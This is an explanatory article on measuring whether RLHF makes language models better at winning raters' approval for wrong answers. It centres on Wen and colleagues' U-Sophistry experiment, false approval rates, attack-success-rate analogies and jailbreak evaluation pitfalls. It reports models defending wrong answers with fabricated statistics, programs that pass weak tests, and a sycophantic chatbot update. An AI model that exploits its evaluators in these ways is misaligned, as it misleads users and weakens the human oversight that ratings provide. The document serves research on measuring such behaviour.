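# Measuring how far training on human approval teaches AI models to win approval for wrong answers

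## Training on human approval, and the four outcomes of a rating

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs, making the kinds of output they judge well more common. Developers use it mostly on language models, the systems behind chatbots, after earlier training has taught the models to produce text. A rater is a person who judges a model's outputs, whether to train the model or to evaluate it.

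A rater with three minutes and a long document will sometimes approve a wrong answer, and training that rewards approval then rewards that answer too. So a model's ratings can go up because it is right more often, or because its wrong answers have become harder to spot. To tell these apart, researchers have people rate outputs from before and after the training, establish separately which outputs are correct, and compare how often raters approved the wrong ones in each set.

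### How the training works

The modern form of the method dates from a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Non-expert raters compared pairs of short clips of a system playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and the system learned these tasks from the raters' choices alone. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to language models that summarise Reddit posts, in three steps that later work has largely kept.

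The first step is to collect ratings. A rater sees a post and two summaries of it and picks the better summary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers ask for comparisons because choosing between two texts is easier than writing an ideal one.

Next, developers train a reward model on those choices. This is a second model, usually also a language model, that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the reward. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives the standard recipe, a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the scores of two outputs A and B into a predicted chance that a rater prefers A:

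$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for correctness, so the scores will track whatever led raters to prefer an answer, which could be its truth, if they could recognize it, or its confidence.

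In the third step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This takes far more scores than people could supply at a reasonable cost, which is the reason *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives for using a reward model. Developers can also repeat the process, collecting new ratings of the updated model's answers to refine the reward model.

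Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people now use "RLHF" for several overlapping methods, some of which skip the reward model and train directly on the preference data. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing public reward model and collects no new human ratings. But people are still involved at the leading companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 mentions paid workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning.

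Where a program can check an answer, as with many problems in mathematics and coding, developers can reward the model for passing the check instead of using human raters. *RLBFF* (2025) names this approach and RLHF as the two main kinds of reinforcement learning applied to language models. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* points out that the checking approach does not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Developers therefore use human approval mainly for outputs where a rater's mistake is hardest to catch.

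### True correctness, human ratings and the training score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on this subject, separates three quantities that tend to get blurred together as "reward". The first is true correctness, $R^*$, which is what developers want. Measuring it typically takes experts, often several, with no time limit, so it costs too much to use on a large scale. The second is the human rating, $R^{\text{human}}$, which usually comes from one person in limited time. The third is the training score, $R^{\text{train}}$, the cheap automatic number that the third step of RLHF pushes up, typically a reward model's output.

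One answer from their experiment shows how the three can diverge. The question was about a passage on open-access journals, which are free to read, and asked whether redirecting funds would improve publications overall or bring publishers more money. The first option was right, but after RLHF the model chose the second. It defended this choice in a short essay with what looked like quotations from the passage, including one about a study that put the gain to the US economy at $16 billion a year. Wen and colleagues classify the statistics as fabricated. The rater approved the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

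So this essay's true correctness is 0 and its human rating is 1. Its training score depends on what the reward model learned from earlier raters. If they also favored answers with figures and quotations, the score would be high, and training would make essays like this one more common. Wen and colleagues propose this mechanism, in which the reward model inherits the raters' weaknesses, the language model learns to exploit the reward model, and some of what works on the reward model then works on people. They call the outcome U-Sophistry, where the U stands for "unintended" by the developers.

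The last link in that chain could easily fail. A language model is trained on a score that stands in for the human rating, and many tricks that raise the score would not get past a person. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model whose barely readable summaries scored high on an automatic measure. Anyone who looked at them would have rejected them, so the damage was limited. A wrong answer that raises both the score and the human rating is a bigger problem, because the person meant to stop it has approved it. Testing whether RLHF produces such answers requires real human raters.

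OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post on the 2017 work, describes an early case in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the robot placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the rater to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues. People rating an essay often have no comparable cue.

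### The four outcomes and their rates

When a rater judges whether an output is correct, there are four possible outcomes, because the output is either correct or wrong and the rater either approves or rejects it. Sorting outputs this way requires a reference check, a procedure whose result the researchers treat as the truth: experts without a time limit, an answer key, a set of tests for a computer program, or the outcome that later occurred. Here are invented counts for 200 essay answers.

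| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 102 | 32 | 134 |
| Rejected | 18 | 48 | 66 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The quantities that matter are all simple fractions of these counts:

- *Verified correctness* is the share of outputs that are correct according to the reference check: 120 of 200, or 60%.
- The *approval rate* is the share of all outputs that raters judge correct: 134 of 200, or 67%.
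- The *correct approval rate* is the share of correct outputs that raters approve: 102 of 120, or 85%.
- The *false approval rate* is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve: 32 of 80, or 40%. Papers usually call it the human false positive rate.
- The *evaluation error rate* is the share of all outputs that raters get wrong in either direction: 32 plus 18 of 200, or 25%.

The false approval rate is easy to confuse with two other fractions that have the same 32 answers on top. Divided by all 200 outputs, they come to 16%. Divided by the 134 approved outputs, they come to about 24%, which is what a user who only ever sees approved answers would care about. Both of these move when the model becomes more or less accurate, even if raters treat any given wrong answer exactly as before. Dividing by the wrong outputs alone removes that effect. (It does not remove every effect of this kind,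 because the wrong answers that remain after training may be wrong about harder questions.)

The evaluation error rate has a different weakness. It combines two opposite mistakes, so it rises both when raters become suspicious and reject more correct answers and when they approve more wrong ones. Wen and colleagues report it alongside approval, correctness and the false approval rate. Their printed formulas for the two error rates use the training score where the human rating should be, but their written definitions make the meaning clear.

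### Attack success rate in machine learning security

Raters approve some wrong answers regardless of training, so we can learn little about the effect of training from the false approval rate alone. Researchers in machine learning security, who study how an attacker can make a system err, face a similar problem. They usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the system errs in the way the attacker wants.

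Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked an image classifier for road signs. They computed a pattern of black and white stickers, stuck it on a real stop sign and photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs. When they filmed it from a moving car and sampled every tenth frame, the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames. (A second sticker design, made to look like graffiti, did worse, at two thirds of the photographs.)

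This classifier was 91% accurate on its ordinary test images, so it also made mistakes when there were no stickers. Eykholt and colleagues therefore counted a photograph as a success only if the classifier had correctly labelled the clean sign from the same distance and angle. The classifier recognised the clean stop sign every time, so this rule didn't change the result, but without the comparison nobody could have known that the stickers caused the mistakes.

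The same rule is still in use. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides successful attacks by the number of images that the classifier gets right without an attack, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats a failure to report accuracy without an attack as a severe flaw. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, restrict the count in the same way and spell out what follows:

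$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{accuracy without attack} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and a weak attack flips 9 of those 90, the attack success rate is 10%, and accuracy falls from 90% to 81%. Counting all the wrong labels after the attack would give 19%, nearly double the true rate. An attack that did nothing would score 10% by that method.

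With chatbots, ordinary errors can make up most of the total. The attack is typically a jailbreak, which changes a prompt to try to make the model comply with a request it should refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine an earlier evaluation in which plain requests, with no jailbreak added, were counted as successes 31% of the time against one model and 52% against another. One reason was that many of the supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The number of tries also matters. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to the more resistant of those models 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random, at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier evaluation scored only slightly higher, at 88%, under a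 similar rule but with a slightly different judge of success.

Image researchers can leave out the images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Where researchers cannot match cases this way, they can measure the rate with no attack and subtract it.

### How much of a rise in approval is real

Suppose developers train the model from the table with RLHF, and its approval rate rises from 67% to 76% (152 approvals) on 200 new answers. There are at least two quite different possible explanations for that increase.

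In one, the model has improved and now gets 160 answers right. Raters are as accurate as before, approving 85% of the correct answers (136) and 40% of the wrong ones (16), for a total of 152. Verified correctness has risen by 20 percentage points, so the 9-point rise in approval understates the improvement.

In the other case, the model still gets 120 answers right and raters still approve 102 of those, but they now approve 50 of the 80 wrong answers, up from 32. The total is again 152 approvals. The false approval rate has risen from 40% to 62.5%, and none of the rise in approval comes from more correct answers. If the training caused this by changing the outputs, it is a case of rater exploitation. The term does not imply that the model intended anything. Training made certain outputs more common, and raters happened to be bad at rejecting them.

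Approval can also rise through a mixture of the two, or because the raters changed rather than the outputs. The approval rate alone can't show how much of a rise after training came from the model being right more often, however many ratings it includes, because the reference check determines which column of the table an answer belongs in.

Developers make decisions on approval alone. Wen and colleagues observe that companies evaluate, train and advertise models on crowdsourced ratings, often from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each. In early 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, using a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI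 followed the users' judgment and released the update that April. The model turned out to be sycophantic, flattering people and validating their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI had measured how much users liked the model but had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Measuring approval without checking for wrong answers leaves a similar gap in the evidence, although sycophancy is not quite the same fault as a wrong answer.

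## The rise in false approvals as an attack success rate

Developers who have both ratings and a reference check can combine them in different ways. The *approval gap* is the change in the approval rate after training minus the change in verified correctness, so it is positive when approval has risen more than correctness. The *rise in the false approval rate* is the rate after training minus the rate before. Wen and colleagues expected both measures to be positive and treat this as a sign of U-Sophistry. The two often occur together but don't have to, and only the rise in false approvals corresponds to an attack success rate.

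### How the two measures come apart

Let $c$ stand for verified correctness, $h$ for the correct approval rate, $f$ for the false approval rate and $A$ for the approval rate. A share $c$ of the outputs is correct, and raters approve a fraction $h$ of those. The remaining share, $1-c$, is wrong, and raters approve a fraction $f$ of it. Adding the approvals together gives

$$A = c \cdot h + (1-c) \cdot f$$

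For the 200 essay answers in the earlier table, the approval rate is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.67, which matches the 67% from the counts.

The equation holds for any test that is sometimes wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the "classical misclassification relationship" and applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that approves every answer, which results in a 100% approval rate however many answers are wrong.

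Suppose a model is right half the time. Raters approve 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so its approval rate is 55%. Here are four things training might do to it.

| Effect of training | $c$ | $h$ | $f$ | $A$ | Approval gap | Rise in $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% | | |
| Wrong answers become harder to reject | 50% | 70% | 60% | 65% | +10 | +20 |
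| Correct answers become easier to recognise | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% | +10 | 0 |
| The model is right more often | 60% | 70% | 40% | 58% | −7 | 0 |
| The model is right more often, and its wrong answers become harder to reject | 60% | 70% | 57.5% | 65% | 0 | +17.5 |

If training only makes wrong answers harder to reject, both measures detect the change. The approval gap is half the size of the rise in false approvals because only half of the outputs are wrong.

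But suppose training makes correct answers easier to recognise, perhaps because the model now lays out its reasoning more clearly. The approval gap is again 10 points, even though raters catch wrong answers exactly as often as before. This is a good result, and the gap makes it look just like rater exploitation. The reason is clear if we rearrange the equation:

$$A - c = (1-c) \cdot f - c \cdot (1-h)$$

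Approval exceeds correctness by the share of outputs that are wrong but approved, minus the share that are correct but rejected. At the starting point, those shares are 20% and 15%, so approval is 5 points above correctness. The approval gap is the change in this difference, so it grows when raters approve more wrong answers or reject fewer correct ones.

When the model is right more often and raters otherwise behave the same, the gap is negative. Each extra point of correctness replaces wrong answers that had a 40% chance of approval with correct ones that have a 70% chance, so approval rises by only 0.3 points. Imperfect raters always understate an improvement in this way, so a gap of zero isn't reassuring when a model has improved, because something else must have raised approval.

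In the last row of the table, approval and correctness both rise by 10 points, which looks like real progress, but false approval rises too: raters approve 57.5% of the wrong answers after training, up from 40%. A user who saw only approved answers might not notice, because wrong answers made up 36% of them before training and 35% after. That share barely changes because the model produces fewer wrong answers. Whether the rise in false approval counts as harm depends on what the ratings are for. If they are meant to stop bad outputs, they have become a weaker check.

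There is a tempting way to save money on the reference check. Developers could measure $h$ and $f$ once, on the old model's outputs, and then work out the new model's correctness from its approval rate alone by solving the equation for $c$:

$$c = \frac{A - f}{h - f}$$

This is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With the old rates of 70% and 40%, it correctly estimates that the model that only became more correct, which has an approval rate of 58%, is right 60% of the time. For the three models with an approval rate of 65%, it gives 83%, although none of them is right more than 60% of the time. When raters barely distinguish correct from wrong answers, $h$ is close to $f$, and dividing by the small difference $h - f$ turns a modest change in either rate into a large mistake about correctness.

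*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem with AI judges on real data. Two small language models answered questions from a multiple-choice benchmark, and two larger models judged the answers. On biology questions, the difference $h - f$ depended heavily on which model's answers were judged. With one judge, it was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. With the second judge, it was 0.18 and 0.53. A comparison that assumed the same error rates for both models gave a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. The arithmetic would be the same for human judges. Since the worry about RLHF is that it may change $f$, researchers have to measure $f$ again on the trained model's outputs.

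### Converting the rise into an attack success rate

A rise from 40% to 60% is 20 percentage points. Security researchers would calculate a different figure because they count only the cases that the system handled correctly before the attack, as in the stop sign example. *SoundBreak* (2026) does this for attacks through sound, and *SAIPAS* (2025) does it for attacks on radar recognition.

For raters, the correctly handled cases are the wrong answers they rejected. The matching measure is therefore the share of previously rejected wrong answers that raters now approve.

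Take 100 questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training. Raters approved 40 of the wrong answers before and rejected 60. They now approve 60. At most 40 of those approvals can be on questions where they also approved the old answer, so at least 20 must come from the 60 former rejections. That is at least a third. In general:

$$\text{share of former rejections now approved} \;\geq\; \frac{f_{\text{after}} - f_{\text{before}}}{1 - f_{\text{before}}}$$

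The fraction above is the same calculation as in security. A rater's accuracy on wrong outputs is $1-f$, and the fraction is the drop in that accuracy divided by its starting value.

The true share could be much higher than a third. Raters might now approve all 60 of the answers on questions where they used to reject, and reject all 40 of the others. This is far-fetched but consistent with the two approval rates. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) derive the lower and upper limits for causes and effects in general. Epidemiologists call the lower limit the "relative difference" and use it to measure how susceptible a population is to a risk factor. Here, training is the exposure and false approval is the disease. The lower limit is exact if the exposure never protects anyone, which would mean that training never turns a wrong answer that raters approved into one that they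 reject. RLHF changes the whole answer, so it probably does this sometimes.

Tian and Pearl's limits also hold only if the exposed and unexposed cases don't differ in any other way that affects the outcome. Wen and colleagues partly meet this condition by computing the false approval rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

Security researchers can count changed verdicts directly because a classifier normally gives the same image the same label twice. Human raters often disagree about the same answer, and Wen and colleagues let each rater see a question only once, so different people judged the old and new answers to it. Suppose training has no effect and every wrong answer has a 40% chance of approval from whoever reads it. Of 60 answers that one rater rejects, a second rater will approve about 24, so a direct count would give an "attack success rate"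 of 40%. The formula gives zero, because as many verdicts change from approval to rejection as from rejection to approval.

### Who attacks, and what the attack changes

An attack success rate can be calculated for RLHF as it is in security, but it is less clear that RLHF involves an attack. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt a definition of an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. A misleading answer produced by RLHF does not meet that definition, because the developers want correct answers and the model need not have any intentions.

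However, the same paper describes vulnerability to such inputs as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The law applies even without an attacker. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) goes further, arguing that when an overseer supplies the signal a system is trained on, exploiting the overseer is part of the training objective. The "adversary" might be a simple optimisation process, such as the algorithm that adjusts the language model during RLHF, which tries many outputs and keeps whatever works, as a deliberate attacker would. So the lack of intention matters for blame, and perhaps for predicting what the system will do elsewhere, but not for measuring how often raters approve wrong answers.

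This attacker can usually develop its tricks only against the reward model, not against the people who later evaluate the answers. Security researchers call this a transfer attack because it is developed against one system and then used on another. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the tricks did not transfer. The comparison with attacks on machines can reasonably include human evaluators. Gilmer and colleagues note that people who make classification decisions can also be deceived, and that even small changes to an image may fool people who have little time.

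A greater difficulty is that RLHF doesn't alter a fixed object. Putting stickers on a stop sign doesn't change its correct label, because it is still a stop sign. After RLHF, the model may give an entirely different answer to the same question, and the new answer may be correct. Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of possible attackers. The most constrained can make only undetectable changes, less constrained ones can make any change that preserves the content, and the least constrained can submit anything at all. RLHF is close to the least constrained, since it can replace every word as long as the result still looks like an answer to the question.

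Only the question stays the same before and after training, so researchers have to treat it as the "case" when they match old outputs with new ones. How well the outputs match depends on the task. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, each question had two options, so a model that was wrong both times chose the same wrong option and changed only its argument. This is close to an attack that preserves content. Two wrong computer programs, however, can have entirely different bugs, and one bug may be harder to find. An increase in false approvals would then partly reflect a change in the kind of mistake. It would still be rater exploitation if training caused it, but it would not show that the model had learned to present the same mistake more persuasively. *Position* (2025), an essay on adversarial machine learning, argues more broadly that attacks involving language models are less clearly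 defined and harder to evaluate than earlier ones.

The baseline is also partly a matter of choice. An attacked stop sign can be compared with the clean sign, but a rise in false approvals has to be measured from an earlier model, and researchers must choose which one. If that model often contradicts itself, raters will reject most of its wrong answers for that reason, and training that only makes its writing coherent will produce a large rise in false approvals. That rise is real, but researchers who started with a more fluent model might find a smaller one and end up with the same false approval rate.

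### When two false approval rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of attack success rates can support a conclusion only if the rates accurately estimate quantities worth comparing. In practice, this requires a valid judge and the same success criterion, distribution of cases and conditions. As an example of a mismatch, they note that nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

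Jailbreak researchers have made comparisons of this kind. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it used the best of 392 responses to each request for its own method and only one response for the rival.

An attack succeeds here when a wrong answer is approved, so small changes in what counts as approval can greatly change the success rate. Suppose each rater has a 40% chance of approving a wrong answer, independently of other raters. If one rater decides, the false approval rate is 40%. With three raters, it is 35% if the majority decides and 78% if one approval is enough. Researchers can use any of these rules, but they have to apply the same one before and after training. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an answer was correct and counted anything above 50% as approval. If raters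 became more lenient between the rounds before and after training, the criterion would change in practice even if the written rule stayed the same.

The requirement to use the same distribution of cases is easy to break without noticing, because training changes which answers are wrong. Suppose that a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, 25 easy and 25 hard. Raters approve 20% of the wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of those to hard ones, giving a false approval rate of 40%. Training then teaches the model to answer all the easy questions correctly and does nothing else. The 25 remaining wrong answers are all to hard questions, so the false approval rate rises to 60%. It rises only because the model improved, since neither the remaining wrong answers nor how raters judge them has changed. Restricting the comparison to questions that the model gets wrong both times removes this effect,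 but it measures the rate only on the harder questions.

The conditions include how much time raters have, what they can look up and what they are paid for. If these differ between the two rounds, a change in the rate may be unrelated to the outputs.

In a study of false approvals, the requirement of a valid judge applies to the reference check. The judge in a jailbreak study decides whether the attack worked, so its mistakes distort the result. The reference check has the same role here, and its errors could create a spurious rise in false approvals or hide a real one. The raters are the system under attack, and the study measures their mistakes.

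Chouldechova and colleagues' discussion of judge error is still useful for raters because it rests on the same equation as the four cases above. They describe two AI systems that jailbreaks truly defeat 50% of the time. An automatic judge is 80% accurate on each system's outputs, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge correctly recognises 76% of successes against the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. For the second system, the rates are 90% and 30%.

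The same numbers could describe ratings of one model before and after RLHF. The model is right half the time in both rounds, and raters misjudge 20% of its answers in both, so verified correctness and the evaluation error rate haven't changed. But raters approve 16% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 30% after. By the conversion formula, they now approve at least a sixth of the wrong answers they used to reject. A researcher who reported only the evaluation error rate would miss this, because raters also became less likely to reject correct answers.

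Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge can be less accurate on one system's outputs than on the other's. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study of jailbreaks in which the judges often misclassified one model's particular way of responding safely as harmful compliance, but rarely made this error with other models. In the same study, the success rate was 24% against one Claude model and 40% against another with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge, which reversed the order. A fair comparison can also require different procedures. For example, comparing toxic language in English and French requires a common definition of toxicity but different tests. Researchers measuring false approvals therefore need to test whether the reference check is equally accurate on the old and new outputs, even if they keep the instructions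 and the answer key the same.

### A high rate and a rise in the rate

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 undergraduates who had studied digital circuits to compare GPT, Claude and Gemini's answers to ten course questions. On the first seven questions, no model's answer matched the official solution. One question, for example, showed a circuit that counts 0, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 and then repeats. GPT and Claude described it as an ordinary counter from 0 to 7, and Gemini described it as counting from 0 to 5. Across these seven questions, the students labelled an incorrect answer as correct in 68% of their judgments.

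The 68% is alarming for anyone who wants students to learn from chatbots, but it isn't quite a false approval rate as defined here. Students looked at two answers at a time and could name either, both or neither as correct. If the 68% counts every judgment that accepted at least one answer, students accepted between 34% of the wrong answers (if they always named just one) and 68% (if they always named both). They also chose which pair to compare and knew which company's model had written each answer, so the companies' reputations may have influenced them. The marking was strict, too. On two of the seven questions, all three models designed circuits that did the required job but broke the question's wiring rules, so a student who accepted one of these had missed only a small error.

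Even if the 68% were measured perfectly, we could not infer the effect of RLHF from it, because the study had no earlier versions of the models for comparison. The rate might have been 40%, 68%, or 80% before any training on human approval. Students might accept wrong answers about circuits because the questions are hard and checking an answer means working through the circuit step by step.

The level of the false approval rate matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on ratings at all, while its rise matters most to someone asking what training did. The significance of a rise also depends on the starting level. A rise of 20 points from 10% to 30% means that raters now approve at least 22% of the wrong answers they used to reject, while the same rise from 70% to 90% means they approve at least 67% of them. Where raters already approve nearly all wrong answers, even a very effective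 attack can add only a few points.

In Wen and colleagues' three setups, two on reading questions and one on programming, raters approved 41%, 47% and 30% of the wrong outputs before any RLHF, and 65%, 70% and 48% afterwards. More than 60% of each final rate was already present before RLHF, so the whole rate should not be attributed to training. If the outputs and raters in the two rounds were otherwise comparable, the conversion formula implies that raters approved at least 41%, 44% and 26% of the wrong outputs they would previously have rejected.

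## The experiment on reading questions and programs

All six of those rates come from one experiment, which took 150 hours of human work. Wen and colleagues released it in September 2024 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They call it the first systematic study of U-Sophistry. Earlier researchers had mostly made models misleading on purpose, by telling them to deceive readers or by training them on harmful examples or with a reward designed to be exploitable. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing when nobody intends it to.

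### Two tasks and two small models

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words). Three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answer to each question. The original questions have four options, but Wen and colleagues kept only the right one and the most popular wrong one. The model chose one and wrote an argument for it. Its answer counted as correct if the choice was right, however poor the argument.

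The programming problems came from APPS, a set of algorithmic puzzles with an average of 34 unit tests per puzzle. A unit test runs the program on one input and checks whether the output is correct. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, so the accuracy of this reference check depends on the quality of the tests.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study. For programming, they trained Deepseek-Coder-7B to imitate reference solutions to 2,148 problems. These are the "before" models. To produce the "after" models, they trained the reading model further on 8,525 questions and the programming model on 2,165 problems, using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF.

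### Three training rewards

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues ran the training twice, each time with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human judgments of arguments that people or GPT-4 had written about QuALITY questions for an earlier study. The judges had no time limit. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt, see two models' answers and pick the better one. Using the general reward model is closer to how a company might train a chatbot, since the comparisons cover whatever users asked.

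For programming, there weren't enough human judgments to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues simulated a rater. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests for each program and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers. Wen and colleagues therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem. The easiest tests were those that most of the "before" model's programs passed.

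They later compared this reward, which was based on the two easy tests, with real raters' verdicts. The correlation was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one human rater and another. Correctness correlated less with the raters' verdicts, at 0.49.

The reinforcement learning for programming therefore used no direct human feedback. The model learned to satisfy a simulated rater, and the experiment tested whether human raters would also accept its programs. In security terms, this is a transfer attack, but with a stand-in deliberately built to resemble the target. We should therefore expect more of what the model learned to transfer than if it had trained against a reward model based on the preferences of people other than the raters.

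### How people rated the outputs

Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers for the reading task through Upwork, a freelancing site. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each person judged ten practice answers, and Wen and colleagues dropped those who did very badly, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued, which left 35. For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, and kept 10 after removing those who were careless or seemed to be submitting work generated by ChatGPT. This screening probably lowered the false approval rates.

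Raters had three minutes for each reading question. They could see the passage, the two options and the model's argument. The passage alone would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so they had to skim it or search it for the relevant part. For each program, they had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

Raters chose a confidence of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Because only answers above 50% counted as approval, "unsure" counted as rejection.

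The pay rewarded accuracy. A correct verdict on a reading question earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. For programs, the pay also depended on confidence:

| Verdict on a program | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and this scheme does so very strongly. A rater who thinks there is a 60% chance that a program is wrong can expect to earn $5.80 by claiming to be certain, $3.20 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by saying they are unsure. Raters can always expect to earn more by choosing the verdict they think is likelier, so their approvals and rejections should be honest, but they can also expect to earn more by exaggerating their confidence. Wen and colleagues therefore warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

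The researchers assigned questions to raters at random and did not tell them which version of the model had produced each output. No rater saw the same question twice, because a question might be easier the second time.

The sample for each dataset had 250 questions. Wen and colleagues drew 200 from questions that the model got right both before and after RLHF or wrong both times, with a balance between the two kinds. They drew the other 50 from questions that only one version got right. These proportions do not match those of the full dataset, so Wen and colleagues reweighted the verdicts before calculating approval, correctness and the evaluation error rate. For example, if both versions were wrong on 60% of all questions but those questions made up only 40% of the sample, each verdict on them would count one and a half times.

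The false approval rate needs no such correction because it uses only the questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 in each setup.

### What happened to the ratings

Approval rose in all three setups, while correctness barely changed.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluation error rate, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
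| Evaluation error rate, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False approval rate, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False approval rate, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Rise in false approval rate (points) | +24.1 | +23.5 | +18.3 |
| Former rejections now approved, at least | 40.8% | 44.1% | 26.0% |

The last row uses the conversion formula from the security comparison.

The paper's abstract gives the rises in the false approval rate as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. In relative terms, raters were 59% more likely to approve a wrong answer in the first case and 62% more likely in the second. Gizmodo's *Human Feedback Makes AI Better at Deceiving Humans, Study Shows* took the figures as relative increases and reported that people were "24 percent more likely" to approve a wrong answer. A 24% relative increase would have raised the rate from 41% to only 51%.

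We can also work out how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. The approval rate and the evaluation error rate both include the outputs that are wrong but approved. Adding the two rates together therefore counts those outputs twice and every correct output once, so

$$\text{share wrong and approved} = \frac{\text{approval rate} + \text{error rate} - \text{verified correctness}}{2}$$

The same relationship holds for changes in these quantities. With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points and the error rate by 7.4, while correctness fell by 1.8. The share of answers that were wrong and approved therefore rose by 9.3 points, almost all of the increase in approval. For the other two setups, Wen and colleagues say only that correctness changed slightly. If we treat that change as zero, essentially all of the extra approval in the programming setup also went to wrong programs.

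The task-specific reading result is worse. The share of all answers that were wrong but approved by raters rose by about 10.8 points, while total approval rose by only 6.0, so approvals of correct answers must have fallen by nearly 5 points. Raters became worse at judging both kinds of answer, and their verdicts ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which means that reversing every verdict would have been more accurate.

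### Compared with guessing

The reading task has only two options, so a rater who guessed at random would approve half of the wrong answers. Before RLHF, raters approved 41.0% and 46.7% of them, which is only slightly better than guessing. Even this may overstate how well they did, because "unsure" counted as rejection. After RLHF, they approved 65.1% and 70.2%, which is worse than guessing.

After RLHF, the false approval rate in the reading experiment was well above 50%, so something about the answers, or about how raters responded to them, led raters towards the wrong option. If RLHF had only removed the clumsy mistakes that gave wrong answers away, we might expect raters to end up guessing, with a rate near 50%. The questions themselves are an unlikely explanation, since raters had approved fewer than half of the wrong answers to the same questions before RLHF.

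Even before RLHF, though, raters misjudged more than 40% of all reading answers, when guessing would have got 50% wrong. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) puts the model's accuracy in the original experiment, with the general reward, at about 52% before training and 50% after. So the raters were hurriedly judging arguments from a model that was effectively guessing between the two options.

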